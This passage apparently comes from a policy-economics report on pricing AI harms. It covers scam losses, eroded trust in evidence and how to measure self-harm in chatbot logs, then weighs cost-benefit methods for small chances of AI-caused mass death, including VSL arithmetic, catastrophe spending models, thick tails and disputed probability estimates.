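That share of $16.6 billion is about $1.5 billion. Counting every scam that involved AI would give about $4.5 billion, because AI-assisted attempts account for 27 percent of the losses in this example. Both inputs are invented, but banks and payment companies hold records that could improve them, particularly on how often customers fall for each type of scam.

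Theft also raises an accounting problem because analysts normally exclude transfers, and when a thief takes $1,000, the victim's loss is the thief's gain. Most people would see no reason to count that gain, and an agency can decide not to, but it should state the choice because the result may depend on it. Other losses are real costs either way. Victims spend hours recovering accounts, which an analyst can price from wages, and banks spend money on fraud checks. If a fraud leads to depression, the analyst can value the treatment costs and lost health as in Section 2. Analysts have no accepted unit for the shame of having been fooled or for an old person's decision to stop answering the phone.

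### Trust in information

Here the method fails earlier, at the step from exposure to response. Researchers studying particle pollution can compare a dirty city with a clean one. Convincing fake images, voices and articles reach nearly everybody, directly or through other people, so researchers have hardly any unexposed group to compare with, and without one they can't calculate a relative risk. Santoro notes that there is no agreed unit of exposure for deepfakes. It could be the number of fakes made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage.

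A few effects have prices. News organisations pay staff to verify footage, companies buy detection software, and banks spend money calling customers back to confirm payments. These costs are worth counting, but they are an unreliable measure of harm because they rise when people defend themselves well and would be zero in a society that had given up checking.

The bigger loss comes when people stop believing genuine evidence, which lets a politician dismiss a real recording as a fake. Willingness to pay is a bad measure of this loss even in principle. A voter gains little personally from being well informed, since one vote almost never decides an election, but gains much more from other voters being well informed. Asking people what accurate news is worth to them would therefore capture the small private gain and miss most of the public one. A survey could instead ask what people would pay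 for everyone to have reliable information, but respondents would have to price something they have never bought and can barely picture.

The British government priced trust in 2023 by counting customers' readiness to buy AI products, but the two are different and could even move in opposite directions. Someone who trusts every chatbot answer buys more AI products and is also easier to mislead.

Agencies could still report counts. Researchers can test what share of people mistake a fake recording for a real one and what share reject a real one, and repeat the test each year. A rule requiring labels on synthetic video might improve the first figure but worsen the second, if people come to assume that unlabeled video is genuine or distrust all labeled video. Publishing both figures would at least show this tradeoff, though nobody could add it to the net benefit.

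### Who would do the measuring

In November, Burcu Esmer of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas proposed a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms (*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, 2026). Their argument addresses the debate in Washington over whether to slow AI development, but it applies equally to cost-benefit analysis, which needs the same facts.

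Independent checking matters because the companies hold most of the data. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations came from its own classifier, applied to logs that no outsider can inspect, and OpenAI chose when to publish them. Standard definitions also matter. If one company counts only explicit statements of intent and another counts any mention of self-harm, a regulator can't easily tell whether a difference in their figures comes from their products or their definitions.

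The rate of harm is hard to define because it depends on what the harms are divided by. For medical AI, Santoro considers dividing them by the number of outputs a system produces, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or the number of patient visits in which AI plays any part. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so for the same injured patients, dividing by outputs gives a much lower rate than dividing by visits, and a manufacturer would prefer it. Dividing by decisions makes the most sense for cost-benefit analysis, since a recommendation that nobody sees cannot change the treatment, but most electronic health records do not yet log these decisions separately.

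As Santoro also acknowledges, even a clean rate would not show that AI caused the harms. Showing that requires comparing similar people with and without AI, or with two versions of it. This is easier with software than with air pollution, because companies often release a new version to some users before others. If they choose those users at random, the users still waiting form a comparison group at no extra cost. Suppose a company introduced a safer crisis response this way and independent researchers could link its users, with their consent and under strict privacy rules, to hospital records. The study could track emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common than suicides, so it would need fewer people. It would also measure the effect of the change that a rule on crisis responses would require.

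## What does the usual arithmetic say about a small chance of mass death?

Air pollution kills enough people each year for researchers to see its effect in death statistics. The AI disasters that worry many experts, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, have not happened, so there are no deaths to count. An analyst can still value the prevention of a disaster by multiplying its probability by the deaths it would cause and by the VSL:

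expected loss = probability × deaths × VSL

Suppose a rule reduces by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans. On average, the rule saves 340 lives, worth $4.4 billion at $13 million each. NHTSA expected its automatic braking rule to save 362 lives per model year, so in this arithmetic the lives saved by the two rules are worth about the same, even though the disaster rule would almost certainly save nobody.

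The calculation treats a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that does far more damage than ordinary ones, like any other risk. Cutting the chance of dying by one in a million is worth about $13 to someone with an average VSL, whether the threat is a truck or a virus.

### A package that passes without counting future people

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives, which many people who worry about extinction stress.

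They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5 percent chance. The AI figure combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Together the three risks come to:

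1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17 percent

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. If such a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then price a package of measures at less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money goes to pandemics, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance get up to $10 billion. The authors judge that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they work out the benefit in three steps:

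- 0.1 points off the risk, for 330 million Americans who each have a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- After ten years of discounting at 7 percent, they are worth $646 billion.

The package passes even though every input is unfavorable to it. The $7 million VSL is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, 7 percent is the higher of the two standard discount rates, and the calculation assumes the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. With the paper's preferred inputs, a 0.5-point cut, an $11.8 million VSL and a 3 percent rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The 0.1-point cut would also just cover the cost at $100,000 per year of healthy life, about a seventh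 of the value HHS uses.

The weak step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Ord's 17 percent isn't used to calculate the benefit. It only makes the cut look modest, since 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the risk in a decade. To defend the cut, the authors ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgment, not a measurement like NHTSA's track tests.

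Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for the pandemic measures than for the AI measures. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no such record for AI, but the AI measures are also cheap. With the same cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on them would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

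### How much should a whole country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a country should give up to make AI less dangerous, rather than testing a list of measures.

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

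The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole country and divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't. The best division is the one at which another dollar of safety brings as much expected benefit as another dollar of consumption, and Jones rearranges that condition into:

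s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, and $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the sum is:

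0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

To find the best share and not just a lower limit, Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In this formula δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, x is spending and α sets how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This share is far above 1.8 percent mainly because effectiveness along this curve is about 0.275 rather than 0.01.

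| Change to Jones's baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| VSL of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could remove anywhere from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small, or money did little to reduce it, or both. If the baseline risk were 0.1 percent, for instance, the country should spend nothing. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to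 Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

### A problem with the units

Jones's percentages look too high for his own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 to each American, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. The spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

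The likely explanation is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. It counts ten years of spending toward reducing the risk but only one year of lost consumption. If the lost consumption counts for all ten years, the best share in the baseline falls from 15.8 percent to zero, and most of the simulated runs also give zero. The 1.8 percent becomes a total of about $1,000 per person over the decade, or $34 billion a year for the whole country.

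That still leaves a case for spending a lot. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. The VSL can't be used to judge whether any real programme could do that. But the first few measures, such as better testing, could easily reduce risk more per dollar than Jones's smooth curve assumes.

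### Estimates that don't use the VSL

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers by a different method. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares humanity's total welfare in different futures and gives extinction a value of zero.

In their main example, AI that takes over decision-making raises growth to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts future welfare at 3 percent. In return for this growth, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. That limit depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The 0.28 percent figure assumes a θ of 1.5. The limit would be 45 percent with a θ of 1 and about a thousandth of 1 percent with a θ of 2. When θ is above 1,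 there is a ceiling on how well off wealth can make people, so no amount of growth can make up for much risk to their lives. Most estimates of θ from people's behaviour are above 1, which favours accepting only a small risk.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. Here they set θ at 1, which gives the lowest answers. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This is less absurd than it sounds because consumption in this future grows by 30 percent a year, so after about seven years the remaining eighth would be larger than everything people consume today. For the same reason, the figure is no guide to how much a government should take out of this year's economy.

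The planner would also pay at least 10 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction combined with a 1 percent chance of delayed extinction. Growiec and Prettner link these odds to Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. But the two 1 percent chances apply only after an AI takeover, which has about a 0.5 percent chance in the paper's illustration of LeCun's view. Someone who agreed with LeCun would therefore pay far less than 10 percent today.

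These results show how much a planner with certain preferences would care about extinction. An agency could not easily use them, because economists chose the formula for those preferences, while the VSL comes at least partly from workers' choices.

### What governments pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat from AI, but doubts that the VSL predicts what governments will spend. She looks at the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, which governments already pay to reduce.

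In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that without such efforts, there would be about a 2.4 in a million chance each year of an asteroid devastating the United States. She roughly guesses that NASA's work has halved this chance. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected lives saved in a population of 340 million. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the government paid around $0.75 million per expected American life saved. By comparison, Jones's exercise uses $7.5 million for a life lost ten years from now, when the average person has fewer years left.

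Shulman and Thornley's package would fail the cost-benefit test if each life were valued at a tenth of the benchmark, or $0.75 million. Their cautious estimate of the benefit would fall from $646 billion to about $69 billion, far below the $400 billion cost. Even with the 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefit would be slightly less than the cost.

But it's not clear that the asteroid budget is the better guide, because Congress may have spent too little. Chevalier's evidence points that way, since 60 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities and only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on it. She suggests that the public may be unable to judge whether the government is spending enough against very unlikely events, and that this would be even harder for AI, where the probability is in dispute. Another possibility is that people care less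 about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. If Congress did spend too little, an agency that used the asteroid figure as its VSL would repeat that mistake in future decisions.

Her second objection is that money spent to prevent an AI from killing everyone protects every country, including those that paid nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. By contrast, Americans who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first.

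### Whose lives count

The number of people in the calculation affects the result more than almost any other input. The table compares different choices for the same 0.1-point cut in risk, using Shulman and Thornley's $7 million VSL and 7 percent discount rate. The first two rows are their results, and the last two are illustrations.

| Who counts | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |
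| All Americans at the end of the decade | $646 billion |
| Everyone, with the VSL in proportion to each country's income | about $2.6 trillion |
| Everyone, with the American VSL | about $18 trillion |

The third row is based on the United States producing roughly a quarter of the world's output. If the VSL is proportional to income, Americans account for about a quarter of the total value of lives worldwide, although they are only about 4 percent of the world's people.

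Under the version of Circular A-4 now in force, the main total would stop at the second row. Shulman and Thornley cite the Biden administration's carbon-cost estimate as a precedent for counting people abroad, but their argument does not depend on that precedent, because the package passes the cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted.

Leaving out foreigners matters more for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $646 billion to the United States, so an American agency that counts only Americans would reject it. Every other country would reject it too, even though it is worth several times its cost to the world. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid. An analyst doing a national cost-benefit analysis will miss that bargain unless they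 include an international agreement among the alternatives.

A forecast of a rule's effects should include other countries' reactions, even when it leaves out the effects on their citizens. Chevalier warns that if the United States slows its own AI development, countries that are more eager for economic growth may speed up theirs. Americans would then bear the cost of the rule and get less safety than expected, or possibly none.

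### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future births. Regulatory analyses normally count deaths avoided, so they leave out the people who would never be born. This omission matters less here than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 belong to people who were already alive in 2025.

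If an agency did count later generations, discounting would limit their weight. Suppose a new generation replaces the present one every 30 years, forever, and an analyst values each one as highly as people alive today before discounting. At a 7 percent discount rate, all future generations together add 15 percent to the value of preventing extinction. At 3 percent they add 70 percent, and at 2 percent they add 123 percent. With no discounting, the sum has no limit.

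Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to use the undiscounted sum. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject the taxes this would require, and they think governments should respect that refusal. They propose instead that agencies count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. The Justice Department did something similar when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If the average American would give $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so they would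 fail an ordinary test based on deaths avoided.

Jones includes the future by adding one generation the size of the present population and valuing each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This raises his estimate of the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. If the lost consumption counts for all ten years, the best share rises from zero to a few percent, so whether the country should spend anything then depends on counting the future generation.

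For dangers that build up slowly, the discount rate matters most. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up 92 percent of consumption to avoid certain extinction in a hundred years, but at 5 percent the planner would give up only 27 percent. Counting a growing population raises these amounts, because in the model it is equivalent to subtracting the population growth rate from the discount rate.

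### From a national total to a single rule

At $13 million per life, a 1 percent chance that every American dies is an expected loss of $44 trillion. An agency that entered $44 trillion as the benefit of an AI rule would be claiming that the rule removes the entire risk. A rule's benefit is only the value of the risk it removes compared with the baseline, which includes whatever developers and other governments would have done anyway.

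None of the national estimates gives that figure for a particular measure. Jones assumes a curve for spending in general and, in the slides, leaves open which strategies would work. The candidates include slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as medical research tools. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested both a tax on AI chips to fund safety research and international controls like those on nuclear weapons, but has not fully described the policies. These would be matters for Congress and diplomats, while a regulator usually has to decide something narrower, such as whether developers must let outsiders test a model before its release.

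Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how fast AI develops. Jones treats safety as something a country buys with part of its income, without affecting the pace of AI progress. If a rule delays a useful model, that delay is also a cost.

Agencies also can't add up the benefits of several rules as if each acted alone. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 1 percent. Safer laboratory practices would halve it, and so would a system for detecting outbreaks early. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points, but the second to be adopted would remove only 0.25. If the two agencies in charge each claimed 0.5 points, together they would claim to have removed the whole risk, although a quarter of it would remain.

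An agency would have to build its estimate from the rule upwards. Take a hypothetical rule that requires outside tests of frontier models, and suppose the risk without it is 1 percent. If developers covered by the rule account for half of the risk, and the tests prevent one in fifty of the disasters those developers would otherwise cause, the rule lowers the risk by:

1% × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 percentage points

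That is 34,000 expected American deaths, worth about $440 billion before discounting. The benefit is zero if the tests never change a release decision, however large the danger. Economists have supplied the population and the VSL, and experts have guessed at the 1 percent in surveys. The half and the one in fifty depend on which companies the rule covers, what the tests can detect and what a developer has to do after failing one.

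## Where does that arithmetic stop being reliable?

The expected-loss formula in Section 6 produces a number for any disaster, however large or unlikely. But economists estimated the VSL mainly from small risks at work, and the disasters people fear from AI have no historical record from which to estimate a probability. For a single AI rule, the guessed probability usually causes far more error than the VSL. For decisions about a whole technology, both can be very unreliable.

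### From small risks to large ones

A worker's choice to accept a 1-in-25,000 risk of death for an extra $360 a year doesn't show what they would want for a 1-in-2 risk. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, call the VSL a local measure that doesn't indicate what people would pay to avoid certain death. They add that multiplying it by a country's whole population can easily give more than 40 years of that country's output. At $13 million each, the total for 340 million Americans is $4.4 quadrillion, or about 140 years of current GDP, which is more than they could pay and so can't be their willingness to pay.

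Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, worked out how quickly the proportions break down. Take a person with $60,000, a 99 percent chance of surviving the year and a VSL of $10 million. As they spend money on safety, they have less left for everything else, so they will give up less for the next cut in risk. If the VSL falls in step with their remaining money, then after they buy a cut of δ in their risk of death they have:

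money left = $60,000 ÷ (1 + δ/0.99)¹⁶⁵

The exponent is the VSL divided by the person's money, multiplied by their 0.99 chance of survival. The payments below are Hammitt's results. The compensation figures come from the same formula with a negative δ, which gives the amount the person would want for an extra risk.

| Change in the risk of dying this year | Risk × VSL | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would accept to bear it |
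|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | about $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | about $260,000 |

People's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they can demand for accepting one. For an extra 1-in-10 risk, the formula gives $2.6 trillion. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a 2004 book on catastrophes, suggested that people might want an infinite sum to face a 1-in-2 risk.

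Hammitt doubts even the $48,600 payment. American households with about $60,000 of income already spend about $54,000 a year, mostly on things like housing, transport and food. People may also refuse to spend more than a fixed share of their budget on safety. If the VSL falls three times as fast as a person's money does, which is at the high end of the estimates, the payment drops to $31,100. But people might pay more because they have little use for money after they die, and researchers have attributed more than 60 percent of American personal bankruptcies to medical spending.

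The arithmetic's reliability depends on how much a policy changes each person's risk, and a policy against an enormous disaster may change it very little. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, and Hammitt's formula reduces the value of that change by only about 4.5 percent. For the illustrative testing rule in Section 6, which lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, the correction is about 1 percent. But the formula halves the $100,000 per person that Jones's reasoning gives for removing a 1 percent risk. Economists already make this kind of adjustment for pandemics. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* scales down the VSL because the policies in its model can change a person's yearly risk by nearly 1 in 100, far more than a typical federal rule does.

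Agencies usually ask what people would pay for protection, which treats safety as something that the people at risk have to buy. If people instead have a right not to be endangered by AI companies, the correct measure is the compensation they would want for accepting the risk. The two measures are nearly equal for one modest rule. For a decision to build something with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the compensation figure is five times higher, and using it treats the public as having a say in the decision.

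### Many deaths at once

The arithmetic also treats a disaster that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. Some regulators have rejected that. Dutch planning guidelines for hazardous plants have tolerated accidents that kill at least 10 people if they happen no more than once in 100,000 years, but accidents that kill at least 100 only if they happen no more than once in 10 million years. An accident with 10 times the deaths must be 100 times as rare, while multiplying deaths by probability would require it to be only 10 times as rare.

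There is some support for giving extra weight to catastrophes. Hammitt says people may plausibly pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, poorly understood and catastrophic, as Covid-19 was, but he thinks the evidence on how much more is weak.

Researchers who have tested whether people are especially averse to accidents that kill many at once have mostly found that they are not. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, two British economists, surveyed people about the London Underground in the 1990s. Respondents put about 50 percent more value on preventing a death there than on the roads, but not because an Underground accident could kill many people together. In 2010 Christoph Rheinberger reported experiments in which members of the public and hazard experts chose between accidents with 1 to 100 deaths. Neither group gave extra weight to the large ones.

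Extinction might be different, since it also ends every later generation. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about this. Most respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. More considered it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. Because the answers changed with the prompt, they are a weak basis for a multiplier.

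A better approach is to count the extra harms directly. When a disease kills 1,000 people in one town, the hospital may fail and survivors may lose their jobs, and an analyst can estimate both losses. Such losses grow much faster than the number of deaths once a disaster is big enough to break a country's institutions. Still, doubling the VSL for catastrophic deaths would only double the estimated benefit of an AI rule, a small change compared with the disagreement over probabilities.

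### When the expected loss has no limit

The expected loss is an average over all possible outcomes, and some averages have no finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman made this point about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result he called the dismal theorem. It concerns thick-tailed risks, where the probability of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

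Suppose θ, the measure from Section 6 of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is 2. Each time a disaster halves consumption, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to the survivors. Now suppose that each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. The fourfold rise in value cancels the fourfold fall in probability, so every halving adds the same amount to the average, and the total grows forever. If each halving were only an eighth as likely, the additions would shrink and the total would settle. Weitzman's formula, leaving out discounting, is:

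value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption = ∫ C^(−θ) f(C) dC = ∞

C is future consumption, f(C) is the probability density of each level of it, and the integral adds up all the levels down to zero. If the result is infinite, society should give up almost anything today to have a little more in the worst case. Weitzman argued that thick tails are normal for new risks, because the true spread of outcomes may be much wider than a short record of observations suggests, and allowing for this thickens the tail.

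William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. The value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall slowly enough. If either fails, the average is finite and ordinary analysis works. Everyday behaviour counts against the first assumption, since people cross roads to buy coffee, which they would not do if they thought death infinitely bad.

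Nordhaus is right that the infinite expected loss depends on particular assumptions, and Weitzman avoided it by capping the loss with something like a VSL for civilisation. But the result then depends on the size of the cap. The arithmetic for AI disasters already has such a cap, because it multiplies a finite VSL by a finite population. An analyst who uses it has assumed away the dismal theorem, possibly with good reason, and should state that assumption.

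Martin and Pindyck (2015) ran into the same difficulty in *Averting Catastrophes*, which models several disasters. To get an answer, they had to assume that catastrophes "cannot be too fat-tailed". One of their disasters is a climate catastrophe that reduces consumption by 20 percent on average. Expected welfare is finite if θ is 4 but not if it is 5, and they cite research that puts θ between 2 and 5.

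Thick tails make estimates of expected deaths unreliable even when the loss is finite. Suppose a disaster ten times as deadly is always a tenth as likely. Each tenfold increase in size then adds about the same number of expected deaths. An analyst whose records cover only disasters that killed between a thousand and a million people would miss more than half of the expected deaths from disasters that kill at least a thousand, because those deaths would come from disasters larger than any in the records.

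### Several disasters competing for the same money

Cost-benefit analysis normally judges each project by itself. Martin and Pindyck show that this fails when projects are large enough to change how rich a country is. A society facing five major catastrophes may do best to avert only three, even if each would be worth averting when considered alone.

Take five identical disasters, with figures that the paper uses for a pair of them. People would give up 37.5 percent of their consumption forever to avert any one, and averting it costs 20 percent. In isolation each is a bargain. With θ at 2, averting one disaster for free would be as good as having 60 percent more consumption. The benefits of averting several add up, but the costs multiply, because each new project takes a fifth of whatever the earlier ones left. After averting n disasters, the net gain is:

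(1 + 0.6n) × 0.8ⁿ − 1

| Disasters averted | Consumption left after paying | Net gain, as a rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 28% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 41% | 39% |
| 5 | 33% | 31% |

Averting all five is better than averting none, but the fourth and fifth projects make people worse off than stopping at three.

An agency can't solve this by starting with the best single project. Martin and Pindyck add a bigger disaster to two of the smaller ones above. People would give up half their consumption to avert it, and averting it would cost a third of their consumption. If the country can avert only one disaster, it should choose the big one. But the best plan overall is to avert only the two smaller ones, which gives a gain of 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for averting all three.

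The paper also applies the model to seven real dangers, including a deadly pandemic, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not AI. With θ at 2, the country should avert five of them, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With θ at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough, and several of the probabilities are other authors' guesses.

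The interaction also gives a reason to act. If two disasters would each halve future consumption, people would pay 40 percent of their consumption to avert one of them, compared with 33 percent if it were the only threat. They would pay more because a further loss hurts more when people are already poorer. An analyst who ignores pandemics and wars when studying AI risk may therefore undervalue preventing an AI disaster.

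When θ is 1, none of this arises, and the ordinary rule works for projects of any size. The problem also hardly arises for small projects, unless there are many of them. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.1 percent of American GDP a year, and a testing rule for frontier models would cost far less. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP, the amount Jones considered, would change what the country should pay to avert every other disaster. Deaths make the interaction stronger. In their 2017 paper, Martin and Pindyck calculate that a plague that kills 5 percent of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, does as much harm as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020), they put the willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10 percent or more of yearly consumption.

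### Where the probabilities come from

The probability of a plane crash comes from data on millions of flights, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge that scientists have no consensus on the figure, but argue that international law obliges states to act anyway.

The table applies four published estimates to the illustrative testing rule from Section 6, which removes 1 percent of the risk. It uses $13 million per life, no discounting, and the simplifying assumption that a catastrophe kills every American.

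| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | below $4.4 billion |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | about $170 billion |
| Median AI expert, same tournament | 3% by 2100 | about $1.3 trillion |
| Toby Ord | 10% in a century | about $4.4 trillion |

The estimates cover slightly different events and periods, but those differences explain little of the thousandfold spread. Superforecasters are people with strong records on questions that resolve within a year or two. In the tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they debated specialists for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and the two groups ended about as far apart as they began. Neither group has a record on questions like this one, because no one can yet score a forecast for 2100.

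The wording of a survey question can also change the answer. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked one set of AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another set about the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, and at least one of the figures is wrong as an estimate of what researchers as a group believe.

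The surveys are also easy to misread. Druzin and colleagues report that more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or higher. But those findings come from two surveys of different people, and respondents to the nuclear war survey judged only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

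A calculation can still be useful when probability estimates vary widely. A rule that costs $1 billion would be worth it at any of the last three estimates. The choice of estimate changes the result only when a rule's cost falls within the range of benefits the estimates produce, and break-even analysis can show whether it does.

### How guesses decided the sums on particle accelerators

Economists and lawyers have already had this argument over physics experiments. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole. Posner tried a cost-benefit analysis of the Long Island machine covering ten years, and Johnson, a law professor, reran it with two inputs changed.

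| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefits | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Building and running costs | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value per life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Expected loss from extinction | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Posner admitted to having "plucked" the research benefit out of the air, so Johnson plucked a different one, and the project went from a waste of money to a success. (Johnson's version seems to leave out the doubling that Posner applied to allow for future lives. With it, the gain is about $950 million.)

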